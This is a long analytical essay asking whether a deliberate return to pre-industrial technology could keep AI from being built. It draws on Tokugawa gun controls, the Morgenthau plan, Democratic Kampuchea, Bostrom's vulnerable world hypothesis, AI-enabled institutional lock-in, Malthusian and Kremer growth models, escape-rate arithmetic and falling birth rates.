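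The Tokugawa government restricted guns to keep lords and bandits from arming themselves. In 1607 it made Nagahama the only town authorised to make guns. It later paid the gunsmiths there a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not look for other customers. Farmers could borrow a gun from their lord under licence to frighten boar and deer away from the crops, and hunters could own one. The village kept track of the licences. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year and lost it to a neighbour because the village thought him selfish.

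These controls worked only moderately well. The government had to reissue its 1661 licensing order in 1675, and lords often pretended to obey such orders while doing as they pleased in their own domains. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) reports that villagers around Edo treated guns as farm tools for most of the period, but from the 1840s they began using them as weapons again, against gangs of outlaws.

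Perrin was right on the narrower point that the guns themselves hardly changed for two centuries. The Japanese knew about flintlocks, which need no burning cord, from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks never came into general use. Few people had a reason to pay for a better gun, since there were no wars to fight and a matchlock scared off boar just as well. Licensing probably also held back change, but its effect is hard to separate from that of peace.

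Japan's shogunate had kept out most foreign traders and banned the building of ocean-going ships since the 1630s. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy brought four warships, two of them steamers, into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate lifted the shipbuilding ban within months and signed a treaty the next year. Several lords bought modern rifles abroad, and in 1868 an alliance of domains used them to bring down the shogunate. The government had held back military technology among its own subjects for more than two hundred years, but it could not hold it back in other countries.

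### The pastoral plan for Germany

In 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury Secretary, proposed removing the industry that Germany would need to fight another war. Roosevelt and Churchill approved a version at Quebec that September. In their memorandum, transcribed by a contributor to the forum thread *America at war! (1941–)*, they looked forward to making Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". The Allies would close the industries of the Ruhr and the Saar, the two main coal and steel districts, and an international body would make sure that nobody restarted them "by some subterfuge".

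The planners were vague about how far back Germany should go. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Morgenthau reported that Churchill had spoken of an agricultural state like the Germany of the last quarter of the nineteenth century. The period is a strange choice, because Germany became one of the world's leading producers of steel and chemicals in those years.

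Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, objected to the Morgenthau Plan for Germany in a memorandum to Roosevelt, published by Teaching American History. He thought the plan would cause resentments that far outweighed any immediate gain in security, and would distract attention from the guilt of the Nazis. He preferred to put their leaders on trial. Roosevelt backed away from the plan after newspapers got hold of it, and it never became policy in its original form.

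Parts of it survived in the occupation. According to German History in Documents and Images (1945), JCS 1067, the directive that the American commander received in April 1945, treated Germany as an enemy state that must never threaten peace again. In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed on limits for each industry. The former president Herbert Hoover listed these limits in a report after an inspection tour the following winter. The *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947) of the Office of Military Government for Germany, U.S., printed the report in full.

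The agreement banned some products, including ocean-going ships, aircraft, ball bearings, aluminium and synthetic rubber. Steelmakers could produce at most 5.8 million tons a year, compared with 19 million in 1936, and only in the older plants. The limit for cars was 10 per cent of the 1936 level and for machine tools 38 per cent of the 1938 level. Consumer goods had looser limits, with textiles at 77 per cent and shoes at 70 per cent. These limits would have shrunk Germany's industry but left its economy far from pre-industrial. The negotiators assumed that Germans could pay for imported food by exporting the products of light industry.

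Hoover argued that Germany could not feed itself under the agreed limits on industry. In 1936 it grew about 85 per cent of its food, but a quarter of that came from territory it had since lost or was likely to lose, which left about 64 per cent. The population of the remaining territory would also rise to about 71 million by 1949 as expelled Germans and prisoners arrived. The limits on industry would reduce harvests too, because German farms used a lot of fertiliser. The agreement would eventually cut nitrogen production to under 200,000 tons a year, although the surviving plants could still make about 700,000. Phosphate supplies would fall with steel production, since much of the phosphate was a by-product of steelmaking. Hoover expected home-grown food to fall below 60 per cent of what people needed even on an austere diet, unless Germany imported large amounts of fertiliser.

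Germany would need exports to pay for food and other imports, but the restricted industries had earned 60 to 70 per cent of its export income before the war. American and British taxpayers were already spending nearly $600 million a year to keep people in their zones from starving. Some of this money bought oil and nitrogen that Germans could have made themselves.

Hoover concluded that the pastoral state was an illusion, which could not be achieved "unless we exterminate or move 25,000,000 people out of it". He said that removing 25 million people would bring Germany down to roughly the population density of France. He did not calculate the figure as the number of people whom a farming Germany could not feed. The comparison with France is loose, because the removal would have left about 46 million people in the four zones, or around 130 per square kilometre, when France had about 75. His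 figures for food and exports support his conclusion much better than this comparison does.

They do not show that the limits caused the hunger of 1946 and 1947, though. Hoover blamed the poor state of industry partly on inflation, a lack of working capital and the failure of the four zones to trade with one another. Factory managers also did not know which plants the Allies would remove, so they could not tell where to start repairs.

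The Office of Military Government for Germany, U.S., warned its readers that Hoover's report was not necessarily official policy, but within months policy moved towards his position. In July 1947 Washington sent its military governor a new directive. *America Has New Plan for Germany's Recovery*, a newspaper report from Berlin in Papers Past, says the directive told him to help Germans towards a higher standard of living and economic self-sufficiency. On 29 August the Americans and British published new limits for their combined zones, replacing those of March 1946 after 17 months. A press report of that day, also in Papers Past, gave the steel limit as 10.7 million tons and the target for industry as a whole as its 1936 level. German History in Documents and Images, which includes the *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947), describes the plan as a departure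 from the de-industrialisation that all the Allies had originally pursued.

The occupiers abandoned the policy because it was costing them money and hurting friendly countries. The Dutch government asked for the limits to be lifted, French and Swedish mines had lost their main customer for iron ore, and Hoover warned that the restrictions would "keep Europe in rags". The United States also wanted a stronger Western Europe as its relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Germany, which had no army and was occupied by four foreign ones, did not force the change. This may be the most discouraging of the three cases for a reversionist, because the occupiers had all the power they needed to enforce the limits but decided within two years that they would rather have German steel.

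Hoover proposed disarming Germany completely for a generation or two, until Germans had lost the "know-how" of war. He thought about forty intelligent inspectors could check that nobody was making arms. This plan would have let tacit knowledge of one dangerous activity die out while ordinary industry continued, so it was much more like a pause than reversion.

### Democratic Kampuchea

On 17 April 1975 the Khmer Rouge, the Communist movement that had just won Cambodia's civil war, entered Phnom Penh and ordered everybody to leave. The city held about two million people, many of them refugees. Soldiers told people that American bombers were coming and that they could return in a few days. The Khmer Rouge emptied the other towns too, and made even hospital patients walk. The new state, Democratic Kampuchea, abolished money, markets, private property and ordinary schooling, and put nearly the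 whole population to work in the fields under armed supervision.

The Khmer Rouge planned to industrialise Cambodia, although their rule looks more like reversion than anything that happened in Japan or Germany and is often described as an attempt to return to a peasant past. *Pol Pot Plans the Future* (Chandler, Kiernan and Boua, 1988) contains translations of several of their plans, including a four-year economic plan from 1976. The leaders wanted to use hoes and hand-dug canals to raise the rice harvest to three tons per hectare, about three times the usual pre-war yield. They would export the surplus, buy machinery with the proceeds, and build up first light and then heavy industry. They hoped to have an industrial base within fifteen or twenty years.

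The harvests never came near the target. Local officials who feared punishment overstated their yields, and the state took its share based on those reports, so people who had grown the rice starved. Others died of untreated disease or exhaustion, and the regime killed people it suspected of disloyalty and many educated people. Kiernan estimated that about 1.7 million people died in less than four years, roughly a fifth of the population.

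The Khmer Rouge leaders kept some modern technology for themselves, including trucks, radios, artillery and a few working factories. At the main prison in Phnom Penh, staff photographed inmates and typed up their confessions. Andrew Mertha's *Brothers in Arms* (2014) describes how China supplied weapons and technicians and helped to build a military airfield. The leaders therefore depended on an industrial country abroad even though Cambodia's villages had gone back to hand labour.

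The Khmer Rouge also attacked villages across the Vietnamese border. Vietnam's army, which was larger, more experienced and better equipped, invaded on 25 December 1978 and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. The regime had lasted three years and nearly nine months. Survivors began to return to the towns. The Khmer Rouge fought on from the Thai border for years but never again controlled the country.

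Democratic Kampuchea shows how much force it took to stop a population from using the technology it already had, even for a few years, and how quickly a better-armed neighbour could end the attempt. But its rulers wanted industry, so the case can't show whether a government that wanted a low-technology country could keep one.

### The enforcement problem

In all three cases the enforcers kept the technology they were restricting, or something more advanced. The shogunate paraded its guns and, from 1620, fired a salvo at New Year. It also required lords to keep guns ready for its use. The lord of the small Mibu domain, for example, had to store 80. The Allies enforced limits on German steel production with armies equipped by the largest steel industry in the world. The Khmer Rouge used Chinese rifles to guard farmworkers.

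The Allied occupation of Japan is an even clearer example, and it succeeded. In the autumn of 1945 the occupiers, who kept all their own guns, ordered the Japanese government to collect all privately held weapons. Enomoto reports that by the end of March 1946 the police had taken about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and nearly 900,000 Japanese swords. American soldiers searched homes in some areas. Even the police helped spread a rumour that the troops had special detectors, and frightened people handed in their weapons or buried them. Japan's present gun laws, the strictest in its history, grew out of this campaign.

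An authority can remove a technology from other people while keeping it for itself, but a worldwide reversion would have to remove it from the authority too. If the enforcer keeps aircraft, satellites and computers, it must also keep the factories that supply them, along with their engineers and training colleges. The people inside this protected sector could still develop AI. If the enforcer gives all this up, it has no reliable way to stop a rival who secretly keeps or rebuilds it. Japan was in a similar position in 1853, when it could do little against Commodore Perry's steamships.

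A reversionist might answer that the enforcer doesn't need advanced weapons if everyone else has only spears. A pre-industrial empire with a million soldiers could easily burn down a workshop that was building a steam engine. Early engines pumped water out of mines, and well over a century passed between Newcomen's first engine and effective steam warships. The empire would therefore have plenty of time to act before the workshop became a military threat, even if news took six months to reach the capital by sea and orders took another six to return.

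This is a good answer to the problem of speed, but it assumes that the local governor will report the workshop. He might prefer to keep it, because a drained mine brings in more tax. The Tokugawa had trouble getting lords to follow licensing orders even though they ruled a single group of islands and held the lords' wives and heirs hostage in Edo. An empire covering every continent would have far more governors and much less contact with them. If there were several independent powers instead, each would also have to trust that the others were burning their workshops.

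### A world government

Enforcement has the best chance under a single world government, which would have no foreign rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for something similar in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

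Bostrom calls the world's present situation the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause enormous harm if they could. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of this condition. He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

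Bostrom's claim holds only "if technology goes on developing", so a reversionist could accept it and propose stopping development. Bostrom rejects this option, arguing that stopping all invention everywhere is hardly realistic and would mean giving up so much that it might itself count as an existential catastrophe. He finds it more promising to delay particular dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

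His main example, a thought experiment, illustrates how enforcers tend to keep what they ban. If anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home from glass, metal and a battery, governments might have had to remove one of these materials from ordinary life, except perhaps for a supply kept in a few heavily guarded military depots.

Bostrom also describes an extreme form of preventive policing, which he calls a high-tech panopticon. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and human officers look at whatever the software flags. He presents this as a possibility with obvious dangers, including tyranny. A reversionist could not use it, because the tags need chip factories and the software that watches billions of people would be a powerful AI system.

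Without such tools, a world government would have to rely on officials and informers, and it would also have to last. The economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) argues that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a leader dies and the successors believe less strongly in the cause, and that richer, freer neighbours weaken them by example. Caplan fears that a totalitarian world government could last very long because it would have no such neighbours, but its later leaders could still lose their commitment to the cause.

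Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) examine that problem in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. They ask whether an institution could preserve its goals almost indefinitely, and conclude that advanced AI would make this possible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An institution could store a detailed statement of its values digitally, in many copies, and correct any copy that became corrupted. It might even store simulated minds to consult when the statement was unclear.

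2. AI systems could interpret these values and carry them out. Unlike human officials, they would not grow old or have to train successors with ideas of their own, and the institution could check them against the original and restore any that had drifted.

3. If the institution also had unchallenged economic and military power, no rebel or rival could remove it.

The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. It also argues that AI would be enough for lock-in, which doesn't prove that AI is necessary. But each step uses something human regimes have never had. Scripture and schooling are the nearest substitutes for the first two, and they copy much less accurately.

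Small yearly risks add up over such periods. A human world government with a one in a thousand chance of falling each year would be more stable than most dynasties, but it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. The only known way to make a ban on AI close to permanent is to build advanced AI to enforce it. A reversionist who wants AI never to exist must therefore either accept a less durable ban or build advanced AI, which means solving the alignment problem that the ban was supposed to avoid.

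Holding technology back is easier if the aim is only to delay it. The Tokugawa stayed in power for 265 years without AI, and a regime that hopes to last two or three centuries does not need lock-in, though it would still have to control the whole world.

### A taboo instead of force

The best reply to the enforcement problem is that force may not be necessary. If nearly everyone believed that building engines was wicked, as most people believe incest and cannibalism are, few people would build them. Neighbours would deal with those who did, so nobody would have to keep a secret arsenal.

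Japan, once taken as evidence for this, had warriors who studied marksmanship as a martial art, with its own schools and secret scrolls, and shoguns who were proud of their aim. The records therefore don't support Michael Ashkenazi, a researcher on small arms whom Enomoto quotes. He argued in 2012 that the Japanese gave up guns because their culture labelled them unmanly and dishonourable, and that other countries should likewise work gun control into the popular ethos.

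Enomoto does, however, describe an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. When villagers rose up to demand lower taxes, they brought their guns and fired them as signals. Lords held back because if they shot at farmers, they would lose the acceptance their rule depended on. The great uprising of 1637–38 was one of the few exceptions. For most of two centuries, people who owned thousands of guns hardly ever used them against their rulers, partly because they feared punishment. In 1610 the shogunate had threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water.

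So a shared norm can restrain people for a long time even when they own the means to break it. But the Japanese norm had several advantages that a taboo on technology would lack. It forbade one use of guns and left people free to protect their crops with them. Both sides gained by keeping to it, and nobody could hide a breach. A man who secretly improved his pump would benefit from it, and his neighbours might never find out, or might want the same improvement.

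The Old Order Amish of North America are a closer parallel. These Protestants reject cars and mains electricity for religious reasons, and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. Their numbers have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000, which is strong evidence that a community can decline useful technology for generations without an army. But each congregation decides which technology to allow, rather than trying to live at a fixed earlier level. Many Amish use diesel engines and compressed air to power their workshops, and they go to modern hospitals. Disagreements about technology sometimes cause splits. The Beachy Amish broke away in the 1920s and soon accepted cars. The American government also protects the Amish, so they do not have to defend themselves, and they do not have to stop other people from driving.

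A worldwide taboo on industrial technology would have to prevent breakaway groups like the Beachy Amish, who split from stricter Amish and accepted cars. It would need to hold in every region and every generation, against people who stood to gain by reinterpreting it. The medieval Church's ban on usury, meaning interest on loans, had much of the support that such a taboo would need. Popes, councils and popular preachers condemned usury, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial. Merchants responded by disguising interest as currency exchange or as compensation for late payment, and theologians gradually accepted more of these exceptions. By the 1830s Rome was telling confessors to leave alone people who charged a moderate legal rate.

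## Whether a low-technology world would stay that way

Bans and taboos tend to weaken with time, as the ban on usury did. A reversionist could still hope that a pre-industrial world would stay that way without enforcement. People farmed for about ten thousand years before anyone industrialised, so the hope is not absurd. To judge it, we need to know what kept pre-industrial societies as they were, and whether it held back their technology or only their incomes.

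### Equilibrium and escape

A low-technology equilibrium is a pre-industrial state that a society tends to return to after a disturbance. A plague or a run of good harvests pushes the society away from its usual condition, and ordinary pressures then bring it back. A large enough disturbance can still push it so far that it does not return.

An equilibrium is therefore not necessarily permanent. Mathematicians call a state absorbing if nothing that enters it can leave, as with extinction, and metastable if it lasts a long time but a rare large shock can end it. Someone who watched either kind of world for a century would probably see no difference, but the two have different escape rates. The escape rate is the yearly probability that a low-technology world begins to industrialise again, which is zero for an absorbing state and small but positive for a metastable one. A reversionist who only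 wants to delay AI can accept a low escape rate, but one who wants AI never to exist needs a rate that is zero or falls towards zero fast enough.

### The Malthusian mechanism

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, described the best-known pressure of this kind in 1798. When people have more food than usual, more of their children survive. The same land then has to feed more people, so each person gets less until the population stops growing.

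Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put this into a short model. Output per worker is:

y = (AX/L)^θ

Here A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land, L is the number of workers, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly crowding reduces what each worker produces. Parents spend a fixed fraction γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so each adult has γy/ρ surviving children. The population is steady when that number is exactly one, which gives:

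ȳ = ρ/γ

L̄ = (γ/ρ)^(1/θ) × AX

Technology appears in the second equation but not the first. In the long run, better ploughs therefore increase the population but not income per person.

If θ is one third and A doubles, income rises by 26 per cent at first. After one generation of larger families it is about 17 per cent above its old level, and after four generations less than 5 per cent, as the population climbs towards twice its former size. After a plague, the survivors have more land each, so they become richer and raise more children until the population recovers. Real recoveries can take much longer than in this example. England did not regain its population of 1348 until the seventeenth century, partly because plague kept returning.

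Ashraf and Galor tested the model on the years 1, 1000 and 1500, comparing the territories of modern countries. Places with better technology or more productive land had denser populations, but the effect on income was about a tenth as large as the effect on density and was not distinguishable from zero. The income data are thin, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The historian Bret Devereaux (2025), in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, calls Malthus's logic ironclad but thinks nearly all his premises are at least a little wrong. For example, Malthus projected forward a rate of population growth from an unusual period, when rapid growth was just beginning.

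Even if the mechanism worked perfectly, it would do little to prevent industrialisation, because it holds down income but not technology. Ashraf and Galor mention that invention could even speed up without disturbing the equilibrium as the population grew. In the seven centuries before Newcomen's engine, most Europeans remained poor while craftsmen began building windmills, clocks and printing presses.

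### Growth spurts that faded

History still offers some support for the idea that a low-technology world could stay that way for a long time. The sociologist Jack Goldstone uses the word "efflorescence" for a period when a pre-industrial society grows richer and more inventive for several generations, then levels off or declines. Many such periods have occurred, and only one led to sustained industrial growth.

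Song China (960–1279) is perhaps the most impressive example of a society that advanced a long way without industrialising. Northern ironmasters smelted with coal, and the historian Robert Hartwell estimated that China produced well over 100,000 tons of iron a year by 1078, several times as much as England did in 1700. Later historians have questioned the figure. The Chinese also had paper money, movable type, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. Invaders from the north-east took the capital, Kaifeng, in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest of the country in the following century. China's population recovered and eventually grew far beyond its Song level, but no industrial revolution followed.

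The Dutch Republic was the richest country in Europe in the seventeenth century. Its people heated their homes and workshops with peat, sawed ship timber with windmills, and invested in trade worldwide. Growth faded from the late seventeenth century as wars and foreign tariffs hurt the economy. The Dutch stayed rich by the standards of the time, but they did not industrialise on a large scale until the second half of the nineteenth century, later than neighbouring Belgium.

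These cases show that prosperity, good government and clever machines are not enough by themselves to bring about industrialisation. But technology did not return to its starting point when the growth stopped, so the world was left closer to industrialising than before. Printing, gunpowder and the compass outlived the Song dynasty, and Europeans later used all three.

### Why Britain industrialised

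Several historians have argued that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual combination of local conditions, though they disagree about which ones. If they are right, a second industrial revolution might not happen for a very long time.

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz found that living standards in England and the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, were similar until well into the eighteenth century. He attributed England's later lead mainly to two pieces of luck. England had coal close to its workshops, whereas most Chinese coal lay far from the delta, and its American colonies supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would otherwise have taken up enormous amounts of English land. Later research on wages suggests that the gap opened earlier than he thought.

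Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) emphasises prices. Wages in Britain were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself there when it would have lost money in France or India. Joel Mokyr puts more weight on ideas. In his account, European scholars and craftsmen came to believe that they could improve daily life by studying nature and sharing the results, and scholars whose rulers disliked their work could usually move to another country.

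In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda tested some of these explanations on the 41 counties of England between the 1760s and the 1830s. The textile industry grew fastest where wages started low and mechanical skills were high. Literacy, access to capital and nearness to coal did not predict growth. Coal mattered little as a source of power for early textile machinery, but it had provided cheap heat for centuries.

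Kelly and colleagues' result on wages seems to contradict Allen's, but both could be right, because Allen compares countries and Kelly and colleagues compare counties within one country. High British wages might have made machines worth inventing, while factory owners preferred to build in the parts of Britain where wages were lowest. Still, if historians cannot agree whether high or low wages helped, they can hardly say how rare the right conditions are.

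The explanations also have different implications for a world after reversion. Britain would still have coal, although miners have taken the easiest seams. Metalworking skill would survive in any world that forged its own ploughs. Of the three, reversionists would have the best chance of suppressing a belief in progress through experiment, at least for a while.

### Why Rome did not

Rome is a test case for these explanations because it was rich, peaceful for long periods and good at engineering. An article in Reaction, a British online magazine, cites evidence that coal use, pollution, building and meat consumption all rose to a peak around the first centuries BC and AD. The article classes this rise as one of Goldstone's efflorescences and expresses doubt that Rome was on the verge of modern growth even at its height.

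Devereaux explains why in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022). He follows the path that Britain took and looks for each step in the Roman world:

1. Britons burned so much coal for heat that they dug deep mines, which filled with water. Owners needed pumps, and a wasteful early steam engine was worth running at a pit where the fuel cost almost nothing.

2. Gunfounders had learned to make strong, accurate metal cylinders for cannon. Engine builders could use the same skill.

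3. Once engines could turn a wheel efficiently, Britain had a huge textile industry with spinning machines for them to drive.

This sequence did not occur in the Roman world. Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun when steam escaped from it, but he had no coal mine to drain and no cannon founder to make a cylinder. Devereaux cannot rule out a different route to industry, but he has not seen a plausible one that doesn't rely on the same technologies in a different place.

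Rome had several of the ingredients for a steam engine, but they were in different provinces, and nobody had a reason to bring them together. It ruled most of Britain, including its coalfields, for over three hundred years. Miners at Rio Tinto in southern Spain drained their workings with a series of large wheels, and Roman millers and sawyers used rotary power. But Rio Tinto was not a coal mine, so an engine there would have needed fuel from far away.

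The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* argues more simply that the Romans were not far enough along. They had no spinning wheel, windmill, cast iron, mechanical clock, compass or printing press. But this doesn't explain why they lacked such things, since Roman craftsmen could have built a printing press from the parts of a wine press and some metal type. Other writers blame slavery. Cheap labour is a weak explanation, because slaves cost money to buy and feed, and an owner gains by getting more work out of each. Contempt for manual work is a better one. Cicero thought the most respectable thing a successful merchant could do was retire to a country estate, which left less money to invest in workshops.

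If The Roots of Progress is right, Rome is a poor guide to how long a reverted world would last. The pre-industrial level that most reversionists have in mind includes windmills and cast iron, and somebody would probably remember printing. Such a world would start roughly where Europe was around 1600, about a century before Newcomen's steam engine. To get a delay as long as the one between Rome and industrialisation, reversionists would have to remove another thousand years of inventions, most of which a village craftsman can make.

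### The case for a second industrial revolution

Farming is the closest comparison to industry as a change in how people live, and people invented it several times. Humans had lived for some two hundred thousand years without farming, but once the climate became warmer and steadier, communities in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes all began to grow crops independently within several thousand years of one another.

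Industry began independently only once, but this doesn't show that it was much less likely to arise than farming. Devereaux argues that the eighteenth-century world was far more connected than the world of the first farmers, so British methods reached other countries before any of them could industrialise alone. We should therefore expect to see only one case whether the Industrial Revolution was a fluke or was about to happen in several places.

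The economist Michael Kremer made a more general argument that invention speeds up as populations grow. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology then grows at the rate gp, where p is the population and g is one person's average contribution. Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that the population is always as large as technology can feed. With θ again measuring the effect of crowding, the growth rate of the population is:

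gp/θ

A larger population therefore grows faster in percentage terms, and growth accelerates over time. Kremer's figures roughly follow this pattern. World population grew by 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, by 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600, and by about 2 per cent in the 1960s.

Population growth can make people poorer, and hungry people have little time to experiment. Kremer finds that, if land receives about a third of output, a sudden rise in population would reduce total invention only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In his model, the problem disappears in the long run because income returns to the same level while the number of potential inventors keeps rising.

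Kremer's data give a rough idea of how long a reverted world might stay at low technology. Very approximately, population grew by half a per cent a year for each billion people alive. At that pace, a world with 265 million people, Kremer's figure for the year 1000, would reach a billion in about 550 years. The actual world took a little over 800 years, a period that included the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Neither figure is a forecast, but both are much shorter than the ten thousand years people farmed before industry, because the population was small for most of that time.

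Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger of any two of these landmasses, which probably also had the larger early population, had the more advanced technology. Everyone on Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of getting exactly this order would be 1 in 120. However, five cases are very few, and larger landmasses also had more plants and animals suitable for domestication.

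The more serious doubt concerns the population figures. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found the better archaeological data at least weakly at odds with steady acceleration, and thought a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. One reader replied that the ancient figures are unreliable, but that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are good. *Population, Population Density, and Technological Change* revises the model to include population density as well as size, which would matter for a world of scattered villages.

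Kremer's model can also show what a lasting low-technology state would require. Suppose that people lose a fraction d of their technology each year, as the Tasmanians lost bone tools. Technology then grows at the rate gp − d, so it stands still when the population is d/g. This balance is unstable, so at least in this simple version, technology would not settle at a pre-industrial level. If the population is slightly larger than d/g, invention outpaces loss, and technology and population both grow. If it is slightly smaller, both decline, possibly to extinction. Kremer notes that adding such losses can produce several steady states, but he thinks they matter only for small places such as Flinders Island.

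Competition between states would add to the pressure. If one ruler allowed engines and grew richer, his neighbours would have to copy him or risk defeat, as Japan's rulers discovered when Perry arrived. Military rivalry can also help inventors early on. In 1774 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson designed a machine for boring cannon, and within two years he was using the same approach to make accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines.

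### The arithmetic of escape

Nobody has measured an escape rate, so the figures here are only an illustration. If the rate is a constant r per year, the share of low-technology worlds that are still low-technology after t years is (1 − r)^t.

| Escape rate per year | Half have left after | Remaining after 1,000 years | Remaining after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | 0.005% |
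| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 69,314 years | 99% | 90% |

A 0.1 per cent annual chance of regaining industrial technology would probably satisfy someone who wanted to delay it for a few centuries. For a low-technology world to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, the annual chance would have to be about one in a million.

The number of regions matters too, because reversion ends worldwide soon after it ends anywhere. Ten independent regions, each with a 0.05 per cent annual chance of reversion ending, have a combined half-life of about 139 years. If all ten belonged to one empire or one strict religion, their outcomes might be linked. In the extreme case they would behave like a single region, with a half-life of about 1,386 years. Unity therefore helps a reversionist, but Europe lacked it during the centuries before industrialisation, and most large empires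 eventually lose it.

History gives only a rough idea of the annual chance that a low-technology world would industrialise. One industrial revolution in about ten thousand years of farming suggests 0.01 per cent a year. Europeans had watermills and good iron in the year 1000, and Newcomen's engine came about 700 years later, which suggests 0.14 per cent. The second starting point is more like a reverted world. A single event is very weak evidence either way, especially since only people in a world that had industrialised could ask why it did.

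The escape rate would also change over time. It might fall as inherited books rotted, as rulers and priests became better at suppressing inventors, or as the population shrank. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every 500 years, the yearly risks would add up to a finite total, and about 49 per cent of such worlds would never industrialise. A world could therefore stay pre-industrial permanently even if its escape rate started above zero, as long as the rate kept falling in this way.

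Our estimate of the yearly chance that a low-technology world will industrialise can fall even when the chance itself doesn't. Half of all such worlds might, for example, have a 1 per cent chance of industrialising each year and the other half a 0.01 per cent chance, with nobody able to tell which kind they live in. After a thousand years nearly all of the first kind would have industrialised, so anyone still living in a low-technology world would almost certainly be in the second. People there could reasonably expect it to last much longer, but the founders of the reversion could not have known this in advance.

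Growing populations and accumulating skills would push the rate up, and on Kremer's account the increase would accelerate. For reversion to last, forgetting would have to outweigh both for thousands of years.

### A decline that nobody forces

A low-technology world might also come about without conquest or sabotage. William MacAskill describes a scenario he considers speculative. People survive the arrival of advanced AI, but with frightening close calls. A religious or ideological movement then wins a complete ban on advanced AI, while birth rates stay low. Over the following centuries, industries close for lack of workers and customers, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in low-technology states that can no longer make advanced chips.

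The best-supported part of this argument is that birth rates are falling. The economist Dean Spears told the podcast Clearer Thinking that women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with around six in 1800. United Nations demographers expect the average to reach two in 2064 and the world's population to peak in 2084. If the average then stays below two, the population will keep shrinking.

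The economist Robin Hanson expects the peak sooner and argues that invention would stop soon afterwards. In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, he assumes that the number of new inventions each year is proportional to the size of the economy. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he calculates how much invention would be left once decline begins. If the economy used to double every D years and now halves every H years, everything it will ever produce from then on equals what a growing economy would have produced in:

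T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, T is about 43 years. Hanson adds the 30 years of growth he expects before the peak, which gives about 73 more years' worth of progress at the usual pace, followed by a pause of perhaps several centuries. One reader objected that a smaller population would still invent things, only more slowly. That is true in any given year, but if the population keeps halving, the total amount it can invent is still limited.

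Hanson makes an exception for cheap human-level AI, which could replace the missing workers and inventors, but he thought developing it in time would be quite a challenge. AI has advanced quickly since then, so his pause would now probably require something like MacAskill's ban.

A civilisation can also stop inventing without reverting to earlier technology. Hanson cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which technology stops improving as the population shrinks but does not get worse, and consumption per person approaches a constant. For reversion, people would also have to lose existing technology because too few remained to run its supply chains or learn its skills, as in Henrich's model. A few hundred million people who still traded with one another could probably keep many industries that MacAskill's scenario assumes they would lose.

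In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson expects the decline to end when insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, outnumber everyone else. He argues in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* that refusing new technology would put these groups at little disadvantage in a period when nobody was inventing much. They would also depend less than their neighbours on the large-scale production that was disappearing.

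This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the Amish population has doubled about every twenty years for over a century. It grew this fast even though a substantial share of the Amish left, according to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a forum post about a book on religion and birth rates. At that pace, today's 400,000 or so Amish would become eight billion in a little under 300 years.

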